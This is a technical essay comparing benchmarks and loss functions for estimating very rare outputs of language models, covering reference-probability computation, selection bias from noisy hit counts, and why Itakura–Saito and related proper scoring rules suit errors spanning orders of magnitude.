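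Yang and colleagues don't describe splitting the events into development and held-out sets. They used the same training settings for the token events on both models, which limits how closely they could have tuned the method to any one event. But they compared alternative designs on some of the evaluation events, such as the token "ActionCode". The set also has only one prompt per model, so it doesn't test whether a method that works on the opening of a story would also work on, say, a request for code.

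### How the selection of tests favours some methods

Independent input tokens help importance sampling. The position-by-position sampler can't even be defined without them, because its proposal is a product over positions, Q(x) = Q₁(x₁) · … · Q_k(x_k), with

Qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ Pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

Here Pᵢ is the original distribution at position i, T is the temperature, and sᵢ is a gradient-based estimate of how much a token at that position raises the target's logit. The random walk doesn't require the tokens to be independent, but independence makes it much easier to run. Each step requires the ratio of the new input's probability to the old one's, and if the tokens are independent, this is just the ratio for the one token that changed. In ordinary text, changing a word also changes the probability of everything after it.

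Parulekar and Liu list the need for exact input probabilities as a weakness of importance sampling over inputs. Nobody knows these probabilities for a log of real user messages, so neither of Wu and Hilton's samplers would run on it as defined. Activation extrapolation would run unchanged because it needs only a supply of inputs. A test set with known token probabilities therefore removes an obstacle that only importance sampling faces.

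Choosing targets at random reproduces the model's own frequency curve, so the least likely tokens can dominate the sample. If the probability of the r-th most common output token were proportional to 1/r, each power of ten in probability would contain ten times as many tokens as the one above it. Of 256 targets drawn at random between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, about 230 would lie below 10⁻⁸ and only two or three above 10⁻⁷. An average over all targets would therefore mostly reflect performance between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸.

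Wu and Hilton's targets are much less lopsided than that, as the error of a constant guess shows. The best constant guess has a mean squared error in ln p equal to the variance of ln p among the targets. If the targets were spread evenly on a log scale over four powers of ten, that error would be (ln 10⁴)²/12, or about 7.1. The published values range from 5.2 (icl, 4 layers) to 9.1 (caps, 4 layers), so the targets are spread widely, but the spread varies enough to make the error nearly twice as large on one distribution as on another. Comparing a method's raw scores across distributions is therefore misleading unless the constant guess's scores are shown beside them. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by drawing about ten tokens at random from each power of ten.

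Events defined by a smooth score favour methods that follow that score. With a profanity cutoff, for example, the profanity score ranks outputs by how close they are to the cutoff, so a splitting method can take its levels directly from the score. For single-token targets, the target's logit can be used similarly, and it guides both of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers.

Yang and colleagues define the event with a yes-or-no indicator and guide the search with a different quantity, which they call a surrogate. For token events, the surrogate is the average log-probability of the target token over the output. They deliberately chose informative surrogates to isolate the problem of learning a good proposal. When no surrogate this informative is available, as when estimating how often an agent deletes important data, they suggest scoring a necessary condition, such as whether the agent issues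 a delete command at all.

Yang and colleagues ran a small experiment to test what happens when the surrogate doesn't quite match the event. They trained one proposal to produce the token "connect" and used it on five events. The error was lowest when the event was "connect" alone, and higher when other tokens also counted or were also required. Even a good surrogate does not help every method. When they gave the token surrogate to the sampling method of Dorman and colleagues, which was designed for events defined by a score, it found no hits for the three targets below 10⁻⁵, though they did not tune the method to each event.

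Differences in rarity can also be mistaken for differences in difficulty. Yang and colleagues found larger savings over naive sampling for tokens in a fixed order than for the same tokens in any order, and concluded that the second type is harder. For "the", "was" and "village", the saving was 1,020-fold in that order and 58-fold in any order. But their method needed similar numbers of samples, 512 and 640, to come within a factor of ten in 95% of runs. Most of the gap arises because the any-order event is 14 times as common, which makes naive sampling 14 times as efficient. Across the five sets of tokens, the any-order events took between 1.25 and 3.6 times as many samples as the fixed-order events, so they are harder, but by much less than the savings suggest.

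### Realistic events or verifiable ones

No test set yet has both realistic failures and trustworthy reference probabilities near 10⁻⁹. Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities could be verified, and remark that constructing events that are realistic, rare and verifiable is a research topic in itself.

One reason to use realistic targets is that they are closer to the failures the estimates are meant for. Wu and Hilton concede that their single-token targets are unrealistic, since a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. The behaviours that matter probably involve long stretches of generated text or actions in the outside world. Single-token events also have advantages that real failures may lack, above all a good surrogate. Testing on realistic events also exposes problems of definition that single-token tests miss. For example, if a model that judges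 replies wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the measured probability of a harmful reply can hardly fall below 10⁻⁴, however rare real harm is.

Verifiable events are useful because an estimate can't be scored without a reference. For token events, Yang and colleagues could compute references from the model's own next-token probabilities, with a relative standard error of about 1% even near 10⁻⁹. For the rarest profanity event, at 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, they had to count occurrences, and the relative standard error was 18%. They also argue that token events keep the central difficulty, because the token can appear at any position and after a vast number of different beginnings, and the importance weight is still a product over the whole output.

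For choosing between estimators, verifiable probabilities matter more than realistic events, because a badly biased method can look as good as an accurate one when its estimates can't be checked. Realistic events are still useful when they are only moderately rare. A judge's verdict or a classifier's score can define events with probabilities from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, which are high enough to measure by counting occurrences in a feasible number of random samples. A method that estimates these probabilities poorly is unlikely to do better on rarer versions of the same events.

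### Choices for a new test set

A range from one in a thousand to one in a billion divides into six bands, one for each power of ten. The researcher should choose the same number of targets from each band and report results for each band separately. The highest-probability bands, where naive sampling still works, show when a more complicated method starts to outperform it. If a band contains too few tokens, as with hex, the researcher should use all of them and state the number, without adding tokens from a neighbouring band.

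Ten targets per band is rather few. If a method fails badly on a tenth of all targets, ten random targets will miss every failure about 35% of the time, while thirty will miss them about 4% of the time. Thirty per band makes 180 targets for each model and distribution. The compute this takes depends on the method. Quadratic Logit Decomposition reuses the same model runs for every target, but an importance sampler needs new runs for each one. Yang and colleagues needed about 25 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 sequences, for the token events alone. When compute is limited, it is better to drop whole bands than to use fewer targets in every band.

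Adding distributions is more useful than adding targets. On the 2-layer model, the difference in loss between Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers had a standard deviation of about 0.72 across distributions. With that much variation, detecting an average difference of 0.25 at two standard errors takes about 33 distributions. Half of the distributions should be held out until the methods are final, and both halves should include code and prose. Some distributions should have tokens that depend on one another. Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution. If that model is a language model, it also provides the exact probability of every input.

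Finally, some events should have several separate causes. The order "the", "was", "village" accounts for only about 7% of the probability that the three words appear in any order, so a method that learned only this order would give an estimate about 14 times too low. With argmax decoding, the model outputs exactly one token per input, so the probability that it outputs either of two tokens is the sum of their probabilities. A researcher can therefore build events with several causes from existing reference probabilities. For example, combining a target at 9 × 10⁻⁷ with one at 10⁻⁷ gives an event at 10⁻⁶. An estimator would return 90% of the true probability if it missed the rarer target and 10% if it missed the more common one.

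## Computing reference probabilities by brute force

Papers on rare outputs use the term "ground truth" for numbers of very different accuracy. The only way to get the exact probability is to run the model on every possible input, which is sometimes feasible. More often, researchers draw a very large random sample and count how often the event occurs, which gives an estimate with sampling error. For some events, they can instead average probabilities that the model computes, which gives a far more precise estimate from the same number of runs.

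### Enumerating every input

Suppose a prompt has five free positions, each holding one of 64 equally likely tokens. There are 64⁵ = 2³⁰ possible prompts, or about 1.07 billion. The researcher runs the model on all of them, counts the prompts for which the target token has the highest logit, and divides by 2³⁰. The result has no sampling error and can resolve probabilities down to 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A count of zero means that p is exactly zero. If the target token has the highest logit on only one prompt, a sample of 2³⁰ independent random prompts would miss it 37% of the time.

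Enumeration also takes less compute than running each prompt separately. In the usual kind of language model, the computation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so prompts with the same beginning can share it. If the five free positions come last, the whole enumeration needs about 1.09 billion single-token computations, barely more than one per prompt. The prompts can be longer if each position has fewer possible tokens. Thirty positions with two possible tokens each also give 2³⁰ prompts, about as long as those Wu and Hilton used but much less varied.

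Enumeration also lists every prompt that triggers the event. The researcher can then divide p among the kinds of trigger and see which kinds an estimator missed, as with the failure regions in the engineering problems.

The main limitation is that an event with probability near 10⁻⁹ consists of a single prompt in a space of this size. Whether a search finds that prompt is weak evidence about equally rare events with many triggers. An event at 10⁻⁷ has about 107 triggering prompts, which makes it a better test. An event at 10⁻⁹ with a hundred triggers would require a space of 10¹¹ prompts. The count is also exact only for one implementation of the model. When two logits are nearly tied, adding numbers in a different order can change which logit is larger, and the affected prompt may be the only one in the event.

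When the prompt is fixed and the reply is random, enumeration gives the exact p by working backwards from complete replies. The chance of the event given the start of a reply is the average of its chances after each possible next token, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. Yang and colleagues note that this is infeasible for ten-token replies. It is feasible for three-token replies, because the model only has to process each two-token beginning to give the probabilities of the last token. GPT-2 Small would have to process about 2.5 billion beginnings, fewer than the number of inputs in Wu and Hilton's reference samples.

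### Counting hits in four billion samples

Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random inputs from each distribution, about 103 billion model calls in total. One run gives counts for every token in the vocabulary, because each input adds one to the count of its single winning token. With 256 targets per run, the reference uses about 16.8 million calls per target, 256 times as many as each method under test could use.

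If a token has true probability p, its number of hits K follows a binomial distribution, which for small p is almost exactly a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 2³²p. The reference probability is K/2³², and its relative error is 1/√λ. The last two columns of the table show the expected loss, derived below, of an estimator that returns exactly p.

| True probability p | Expected hits λ | Relative error | Itakura–Saito loss of a perfect estimator | Squared error in ln p of a perfect estimator |
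|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% | 0.0012 | 0.0023 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,295 | 1.5% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

The reference is therefore very accurate for the largest probabilities in Wu and Hilton's range and poor for the smallest. A token with no hits may still have a nonzero probability, though it is probably below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ (a 95% upper limit). Wu and Hilton leave such tokens out of their plots.

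Smaller reference samples have the same problem at higher probabilities. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies per request, so their smallest possible nonzero estimate is 10⁻⁴, from a single hit. The usual 95% interval for one hit runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a range of more than two orders of magnitude.

Parulekar and Liu reused Wu and Hilton's reference probabilities. This makes the two sets of results easier to compare, but both papers share any sampling errors in those probabilities. Agreement between the papers on a method's score is therefore not evidence that the reference probabilities are right.

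### Selection on noisy counts

Wu and Hilton set the lower cutoff for their targets at a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to 4.3 hits in 2³² samples. A token therefore needs at least five hits to qualify, so the lowest possible reference probability in the test set is 5/2³², or 1.16 × 10⁻⁹.

This cutoff favors tokens that happen to get more hits than expected. Among tokens whose true probability is exactly 10⁻⁹, about 57% get four hits or fewer and drop out. The other 43% average 6.2 hits, so their reference probabilities are on average 45% too high. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has a 6.7% chance of qualifying, and if it does, its reference probability is at least 2.3 times the true one. An estimator that returned the true probability for such a token would appear to underestimate it.

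A token with five hits, however, could be a rare one that was lucky or a more common one that was unlucky, so its reference may be too high or too low. The chance of exactly five hits is 4% at a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, 17% at 10⁻⁹ and 7% at 2 × 10⁻⁹. The average error therefore depends on how many tokens have each probability. If the number of tokens per power of ten in probability p is proportional to p⁻ˢ, tokens with k hits have an average true probability corresponding to k − s expected hits. Under the 1/r frequency curve, s is 1, and tokens with five hits are overestimated by 25% on average. If every power of ten contains the same number of tokens, s is 0 and the errors average to zero.

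Parulekar and Liu's counts of targets by number of hits give an estimate of s for this test set. Over the three models, 1,310 of the 5,926 targets have 5 to 19 hits, 718 have 20 to 49, and 977 have 50 to 199. That is about 2,060, 1,770 and 1,610 targets per power of ten, which gives an s of roughly 0.1. If the trend continues below the cutoff, the references of five-hit tokens are only 2% or 3% too high on average. Individual references can still be off by a factor of two, but the selection has probably not shifted the average much. Selection could matter much more on a test set with a steeper frequency curve.

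A researcher can remove the selection effect altogether by using two independent samples, one to choose the targets and the other to measure them. The second count is unbiased for every target. It can be zero (1.4% of the time at p = 10⁻⁹ with 2³² samples), so the researcher must decide in advance how to score such targets.

### What a perfect estimator would score

Because the reference is noisy, an estimator that always returned the true probability would still have a loss above zero. To find how large it is, write the reference as p(1 + ε), where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√λ. When the estimate equals p, the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of reference to estimate, becomes

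(1 + ε) − ln(1 + ε) − 1 ≈ ε²/2,

and its average is 1/(2λ). The squared error in ln p is [ln(1 + ε)]² ≈ ε², with an average of 1/λ. At p = 10⁻⁹ these are 0.12 and 0.23. Both are approximations for small ε, and they ignore the selection of targets. Averaging over the Poisson distribution, restricted to counts of five or more, gives 0.10 and 0.16.

These losses are small compared with those of current methods. Based on Parulekar and Liu's counts of targets by number of hits, they average about 0.016 over the whole test set for the Itakura–Saito loss and 0.03 for the squared error. The lowest scores that Wu and Hilton report for any method on any distribution are 0.55 and 1.02, so noise in the reference accounts for at most about 3% of any score they report. If a future method reduced its average Itakura–Saito loss to 0.05, about a third of that would be noise, and the present references would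 be too noisy to guide further improvement.

Noise in the reference also affects comparisons between methods less than it affects the scores themselves. The Itakura–Saito loss can be written as

p_ref/p̂ + ln p̂ − ln p_ref − 1.

The term ln p_ref is the same for every method, so it cancels when two methods are compared. The only other term that contains the reference is proportional to it, so if the reference is unbiased, the expected difference in loss is exactly what it would be with the true p. Squared log error doesn't have this property because the logarithm of a noisy count is too low on average, by about 1/(2λ), which slightly favours methods that underestimate. At p = 10⁻⁹, this is equivalent to lowering the reference by about 12%.

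### Filtering by number of hits

Parulekar and Liu test whether noise in the reference probabilities confounds their results. They estimate that the standard deviation of log₁₀ p_ref is at most 0.19 in the group with the fewest hits. For the estimators they ran repeatedly, the standard deviation of the errors across tokens is much larger, between 0.6 and 3.1. Reference noise would therefore account for at most about a tenth of the variance, too little to explain why the errors are so scattered.

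Parulekar and Liu then repeated their main comparison, between their own splitting method and Quadratic Logit Decomposition, first keeping only targets with at least 20 hits and then only those with at least 50. These filters limit the relative error of the reference to about 22% and 14%. The comparison used a loss that penalises over- and underestimates about equally. On the full test set, splitting did better on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and was roughly level on the 2-layer model. After filtering, it no longer did better on all the models, and the result changed most on the 2-layer model. When they gave rarer targets more weight, splitting stayed ahead under both filters.

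It would be easy to conclude that noise had produced splitting's original advantage. The scores by number of hits point to a different explanation. These are the average losses on the 2-layer model:

| Number of hits | Targets | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 413 | 108.0 | 18.5 |
| 20 to 49 | 246 | 76.0 | 17.4 |
| 50 to 199 | 311 | 50.6 | 20.7 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 465 | 36.1 | 28.4 |
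| 2,000 or more | 516 | 14.9 | 89.2 |

A perfect estimator would lose only about 0.1 on the rarest targets under this loss too, so noise can't produce the gap between 108.0 and 18.5. Splitting is much better on the rare targets and much worse on the most common ones. Over all targets, the average loss is 53 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 40 for splitting. Keeping only targets with at least 50 hits reverses the order, to 31 and 51, because it removes the targets on which splitting does best.

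Filtering by the number of hits also filters by rarity, since the number of hits is the reference probability multiplied by a constant. A filtered average therefore covers a different set of probabilities from an unfiltered one. Comparing methods within each hit-count group avoids this problem. The group with 50 to 199 hits is the most useful here, because its references are accurate to about 14% or better and its probabilities are only about 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸. In that group, splitting has the lower loss on all three models.

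### Summing probabilities instead of counting hits

Counting uses only the token the model outputs. When replies are random, the model also computes the probability of every token it could have output at each step, and Yang and colleagues compute their references from these probabilities.

The event is that a token v appears somewhere in a reply of L tokens. If it appears, it does so for the first time at exactly one position, so p is the sum over positions of the probability that the first appearance is there. At position t, this requires that v has not appeared before and that the model then outputs it. Given the earlier tokens, the model's own next-token distribution gives the probability of the second step exactly. The researcher therefore generates an ordinary reply, known as a rollout, and calculates

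h = Σₜ Pr(v | prompt and tokens before t) · [1 if v has not yet appeared, otherwise 0], for t from 1 to L.

The average of h over many rollouts is an unbiased estimate of p. Every rollout contributes a positive amount, even if v never appears. The model computes next-token probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so the same rollouts give an estimate for every token.

How much this helps depends on how evenly the probability is spread over rollouts. If v has a chance of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 positions, regardless of the earlier tokens, then h is 10⁻⁹ in practically every rollout, and a single rollout is enough. If v is instead possible in only one rollout in 10,000, where its chance is 10⁻⁵, the probability is again 10⁻⁹. But a million rollouts then include only about 100 where v is possible, which gives a relative error of about 10%.

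The next table shows the reference errors that Yang and colleagues report for the rarest event in each of several types. The last column gives the relative error of counting hits in the same rollouts, calculated from the naive sampling formula.

| Rarest event | Reference probability | Rollouts | Reported relative error | Relative error from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 50, GPT-2 Small | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,024,000 | 0.74% | 1,570% |
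| One token in 10, Gemma-2 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,024,000 | 1.32% | 3,010% |
| Three tokens in order, GPT-2 Small | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 512,000 | 7.16% | 125% |
| Three tokens in any order, GPT-2 Small | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 512,000 | 9.17% | 72% |
| Profanity score above 0.999, Gemma-2 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 512,000 | 17.7% | 17.7% |

To estimate a single-token probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 10%, naive sampling takes about 10¹¹ rollouts. It would need about 5 × 10¹² to match the reference's 1.32% error for the Gemma-2 token, so each reference rollout replaces about five million naive ones. The references for all the single-token events took about 3% of the forward passes that Yang and colleagues used for these events.

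For three tokens, the same method can replace only the last step with a probability. The other two tokens must appear in a rollout before it contributes, so each rollout is worth about 300 ordinary ones when the order is fixed and about 60 when it isn't. For the profanity events, Yang and colleagues only counted occurrences, so the last row shows no gain.

The reported errors are calculated from the spread of h among the sampled rollouts, so they can be too small when the sample misses rare rollouts with large h. Counting in a very large sample is less prone to this problem. For example, if one rollout in ten million begins in a way that gives v a 1% chance of coming next, these beginnings add 10⁻⁹ to p, but about 90% of samples of 1,024,000 rollouts would contain none of them. In those samples, the reference would be too low by 10⁻⁹, possibly half the true value, while its reported error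 stayed near 1%. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened. A good check is to compare the reference with an unbiased estimator that searches for the event, since it may find beginnings that ordinary rollouts miss. If that estimator repeatedly gives higher values, the reference may be too low.

### When the reference method beats the contestants

One objection to these tests is that the first-hit calculation, which provides the reference probabilities, already solves the problem the estimators are meant to solve. Yang and colleagues train each proposal on 300 batches of 128 rollouts, or 38,400 in total. With the spread implied by the reported errors, the same number of first-hit rollouts would estimate the probability of the rarest GPT-2 token to within about 4% and that of the rarest Gemma-2 token to within about 7%. Those rollouts would also provide estimates for every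 other token in the vocabulary, whereas each proposal is trained for a single event. There would therefore be no reason to train a proposal just to find out how often a given token appears.

Yang and colleagues anticipate this and don't let the methods they compare use the calculation. They require every method to estimate p from a yes-or-no indicator of whether the event occurred, reweighted where necessary. They argue that token events stand in for general rare events, most of which can't be broken down into next-token probabilities in this way. If the event is that an agent deletes important data, the model's output doesn't give the probability of the whole event at any position. A method that depended on such a breakdown would score well on the test but be useless on the problems the test represents.

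The rule is reasonable for that purpose, but it excludes the special structure of token events only from the final estimate. The surrogate that guides proposal training still comes from the same next-token probabilities. Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a rough signal correlated with the event is much easier to find than an exact breakdown of its probability. That is plausible for many events, but token events can't test it because their signal is unusually good. The results therefore show how well a method can learn a proposal from a good signal, not which method is best for token events. It would help if such comparisons also included the first-hit calculation, marked as ineligible and run at the same budget as the competing methods, to show readers how much the special structure helps.

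Wu and Hilton's setting has no equivalent calculation, because argmax decoding keeps only the most likely next token. A researcher can still combine sampling with enumeration. Inputs in the icl distribution end with a random letter and a final "for", so the researcher could sample the beginning and then run the model with all 26 letters. Only the last two of the 29 tokens need recomputing for each letter, so the 26 inputs take about 2.7 times the compute of one. If hits for different letters are unrelated, this method is as precise as ordinary sampling with about nine times the compute.

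### Choosing the size of the reference sample

A relative error of r in the reference adds about r²/2 to the Itakura–Saito loss of every method, so a researcher planning a test should first choose r small enough that r²/2 is well below the differences the test is meant to detect. Computing the references by counting then takes 1/(r²p) samples, where p is the lowest probability in the test set.

| Hits needed | Relative error r | Added Itakura–Saito loss | Lowest p within reach of 2³² samples | Samples needed at p = 10⁻⁹ |
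|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 0.02 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 14% | 0.01 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 10% | 0.005 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| 400 | 5% | 0.001 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10¹¹ |

When the event allows a first-hit calculation, the researcher can run a small pilot sample, divide the standard deviation of h by its mean to get s, and then use (s/r)² rollouts for a relative error of r. The errors that Yang and colleagues report imply an s of about 7.5 for the rarest GPT-2 token and 13 for the rarest Gemma-2 token, so a relative error of 10% would take about 5,600 and 18,000 rollouts. If s keeps growing as the pilot gets larger, a few unusual rollouts account for much of the probability, and the sample should be much larger than the formula gives.

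The published results should include the number of hits for every target, or the standard error if the reference doesn't come from counting, so that readers can apply their own cutoff. Researchers who drop targets with few hits should say how many they dropped from each power of ten, since the filter removes the rarest events first. They could instead keep all the targets and give less weight to those with noisy references, but the weighting makes little difference for current estimators. With errors as scattered as the ones Parulekar and Liu found, the ideal weight for a target with five hits is at most about a tenth lower than for a target with a perfect reference.

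A simulation can show whether the noise matters for a particular ranking. The researcher replaces each target's count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is that count, then recalculates every method's score, and repeats both steps a thousand times. If the order of two methods changes in a sizeable share of the repetitions, the reference sample is too small to rank them reliably.

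## Choosing a loss function for errors that span orders of magnitude

A researcher who has reference probabilities still needs a loss function to score each estimate. Squared error, the most familiar one, fails for very small probabilities. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of 10⁻¹² is a thousand times too low, but its squared error (p̂ − p)² is only about 10⁻¹⁸. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ is ten times too high, and its squared error is still only 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷. For a target with probability 10⁻⁵, an estimate that is just 1% off has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁴, over a hundred times larger than either. The rarer target would therefore barely affect an average over both, and a method could return zero for every very rare event with almost no penalty.

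A better loss should depend only on the ratio of the estimate p̂ to the true probability p, so that a tenfold error adds the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. It should also be proper, meaning that someone unsure of the true probability minimizes their expected loss by reporting its mean. No loss with both properties can also penalize overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, though that seems the natural default, so researchers should know how their loss treats each.

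### Two losses that depend on the ratio

Published comparisons mostly use two losses:

squared log error = [ln(p/p̂)]²

Itakura–Saito loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The second loss is named after Itakura and Saito, who published it in 1968 in work on telephony. Both losses are zero when the estimate is right and positive otherwise. Squared log error is in units of squared orders of magnitude when computed with base-10 logarithms, and is smaller than with natural logarithms by a factor of (ln 10)², or 5.30, so a paper should state which base it uses. The table uses natural logarithms.

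| Estimate wrong by a factor of | Squared log error, either direction | Itakura–Saito, too low | Itakura–Saito, too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 5.30 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 21.2 | 94.4 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 84.8 | 9,990 | 8.21 |

For small errors the choice hardly matters, because Itakura–Saito loss is then close to half the squared log error, whether the estimate is too high or too low. For large errors, squared log error grows with the square of the number of orders of magnitude by which the estimate is off. Itakura–Saito loss grows in proportion to the factor by which the estimate is off when it is too low, but only with the logarithm of that factor when it is too high. Under Itakura–Saito loss, one estimate that is 10,000 times too low adds as much loss as about 7,100 estimates that are ten times too high.

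### The best report when the truth is uncertain

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe (*Proper local scoring rules*, 2011). According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), meteorologists were the first to use these rules, to summarize how well probability forecasts perform, and economists use them to elicit people's beliefs.

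*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) gives absolute error as an example of an improper scoring rule. A forecaster who reports probability p̂ receives a penalty of |y − p̂|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p̂) + (1 − p)p̂. Whenever p is below one half, this is lowest at p̂ = 0, so a forecaster would score best by reporting a probability of exactly 0 for every rare event.

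In a benchmark, the loss compares p̂ with a reference probability instead of a single outcome, but a similar problem arises, because the information an estimator collects is usually compatible with many values of p. Treat p as uncertain, with mean μ. The expected squared log error is then

E[(ln p − ln p̂)²] = Var(ln p) + (E[ln p] − ln p̂)².

Only the second term depends on the report p̂, and it is zero when ln p̂ equals E[ln p]. The best report is therefore the geometric mean of p. The expected Itakura–Saito loss is

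μ/p̂ + ln p̂ − E[ln p] − 1,

and its derivative with respect to p̂ is (p̂ − μ)/p̂². This is negative below μ and positive above it, so the best report is the ordinary mean.

The two means can be far apart. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, the ordinary mean is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ and the geometric mean is 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 16 times lower.

| Report | Expected squared log error | Expected Itakura–Saito loss |
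|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.9 | 14.8 |
| Ordinary mean, 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 19.6 | 2.8 |

The main argument for the ordinary mean is that adding the means of several quantities gives the mean of their total, which is not generally true of geometric means. If 100 different harmful outputs each have this uncertain probability, their expected total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ per run, or 50 harmful outputs in a million runs. Adding the geometric means would predict about three.

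The choice of loss affects the estimates, because developers use the loss to choose an estimator's settings. Wu and Hilton tuned the temperatures of their importance samplers to minimise Itakura–Saito loss, and they fitted the correction to each method's estimates separately for each loss. A correction that minimises squared log error pulls the estimates towards geometric means, which are too low for predicting the number of failures.

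Parulekar and Liu write that a proper loss encourages an estimator to report its "unbiased best estimate". Such a loss favours estimates that equal the average true probability of the targets that receive them. An estimator can lack this property even if it is unbiased over repeated runs. Suppose an unbiased estimator's results scatter so that ln p̂ has a normal distribution with standard deviation ln 2, which makes it typically wrong by a factor of about two. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale, the targets to which it assigns 10⁻⁸ have an average true probability of 1.62 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying every estimate by 1.62 removes this error and lowers the expected Itakura–Saito loss from 0.38 to 0.24, even though the estimates are then 62% too high on average over repeated runs.

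### Where the asymmetry comes from

The lopsided penalties of Itakura–Saito loss follow from decisions that depend on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Buja and colleagues show that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of simpler losses, each of which penalizes an estimate for being on the wrong side of one threshold. For rare failures, the threshold can be the failure probability at which a developer decides not to release a model.

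Let the release be worth 1 unit, and let failures cost p/t units in total, so that the developer breaks even when p equals the threshold t. The developer releases the model if p̂ is below t. There are two ways to go wrong:

- If p̂ < t < p, the developer releases a model that should have stayed back and loses p/t − 1.
- If p < t < p̂, the developer holds back a model that was good enough and forgoes 1 − p/t.

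Different developers have different thresholds. Adding up the losses over thresholds spread evenly on a log scale gives, for an underestimate,

∫ (p/t − 1) dt/t, for t from p̂ to p, = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is the Itakura–Saito loss. The corresponding integral of 1 − p/t for an overestimate gives the same formula. Holding back a good model never costs more than the 1 unit it was worth, whereas releasing a bad one can cost any multiple of that. This is why the loss rises so steeply for underestimates and so slowly for overestimates.

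The result is a good reason to use Itakura–Saito loss when the estimates will inform decisions of this kind, but it doesn't show that the loss's asymmetry is right for every purpose. *Proper local scoring rules* points out that any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule, so decisions with different consequences would lead to different losses.

### The power family

Parulekar and Liu place squared error and Itakura–Saito loss in a single family. In the notation used here, its members are

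B_α(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p) t^(−α) dt, for t from p to p̂.

The integral moves from the truth to the estimate. At each point t on the way it adds the distance from the truth, multiplied by a weight t^(−α), which is larger for smaller probabilities if α is positive. Losses of this form, with any positive weight function, are examples of Bregman divergences. For α = 0 the weight is constant and the integral is (p̂ − p)²/2, which is half the squared error. For α = 2 it is

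∫ (1/t − p/t²) dt = ln(p̂/p) + p/p̂ − 1,

which is Itakura–Saito loss again.

Every loss B_α in the family is proper. Its derivative with respect to p̂ is (p̂ − p)p̂^(−α). If p is uncertain with mean μ, the expected derivative is (p̂ − μ)p̂^(−α), which changes from negative to positive at p̂ = μ for every α, so the expected loss is lowest there.

Most members do depend on scale, however. Substituting t = pu gives

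B_α(p, p̂) = p^(2−α) · ∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, for u from 1 to p̂/p.

The integral now depends only on the ratio p̂/p, but the factor in front of it depends on p. For squared error the factor is p², so a tenfold error adds 100 million times as much loss at p = 10⁻⁵ as at p = 10⁻⁹. For α = 1.5 it adds 100 times as much. Parulekar and Liu remove this dependence by multiplying the loss for each target by p^(α−2), which cancels the factor. Itakura–Saito loss needs no multiplier because its factor is already p⁰ = 1.

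The value α = 1.5 is special because it treats reciprocal errors equally. For an estimate m times too low, the substitution u = 1/v turns the integral into

∫ (v − 1) v^(α−3) dv, for v from 1 to m.

For an estimate m times too high, the power of v is −α instead of α − 3. The two powers agree when α = 1.5, and the loss after rescaling is then

2(√m + 1/√m − 2)

in either direction. A factor of 10 costs 2.96 and a factor of 100 costs 16.2.

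The same substitution shows that replacing α with 3 − α swaps the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. The table gives the rescaled loss for several values of α. Its last column gives the report with the lowest expected rescaled loss when p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, as in the earlier example.

| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Best report in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
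| 0 (half the squared relative error) | 0.41 | 40.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 (log-loss, for rare events) | 1.40 | 6.70 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1.5 (symmetric) | 2.96 | 2.96 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The row for α = 0 shows a problem with squared relative error, (p̂/p − 1)². This loss depends only on the ratio p̂/p, but it penalises an estimate of zero barely more than a tenfold underestimate and far less than a tenfold overestimate. Log-loss, a standard loss for training classifiers, has the weight 1/[t(1 − t)], which is nearly 1/t for small t, so once rescaled it penalises overestimates of rare events more than underestimates.

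### Why no loss has all three properties

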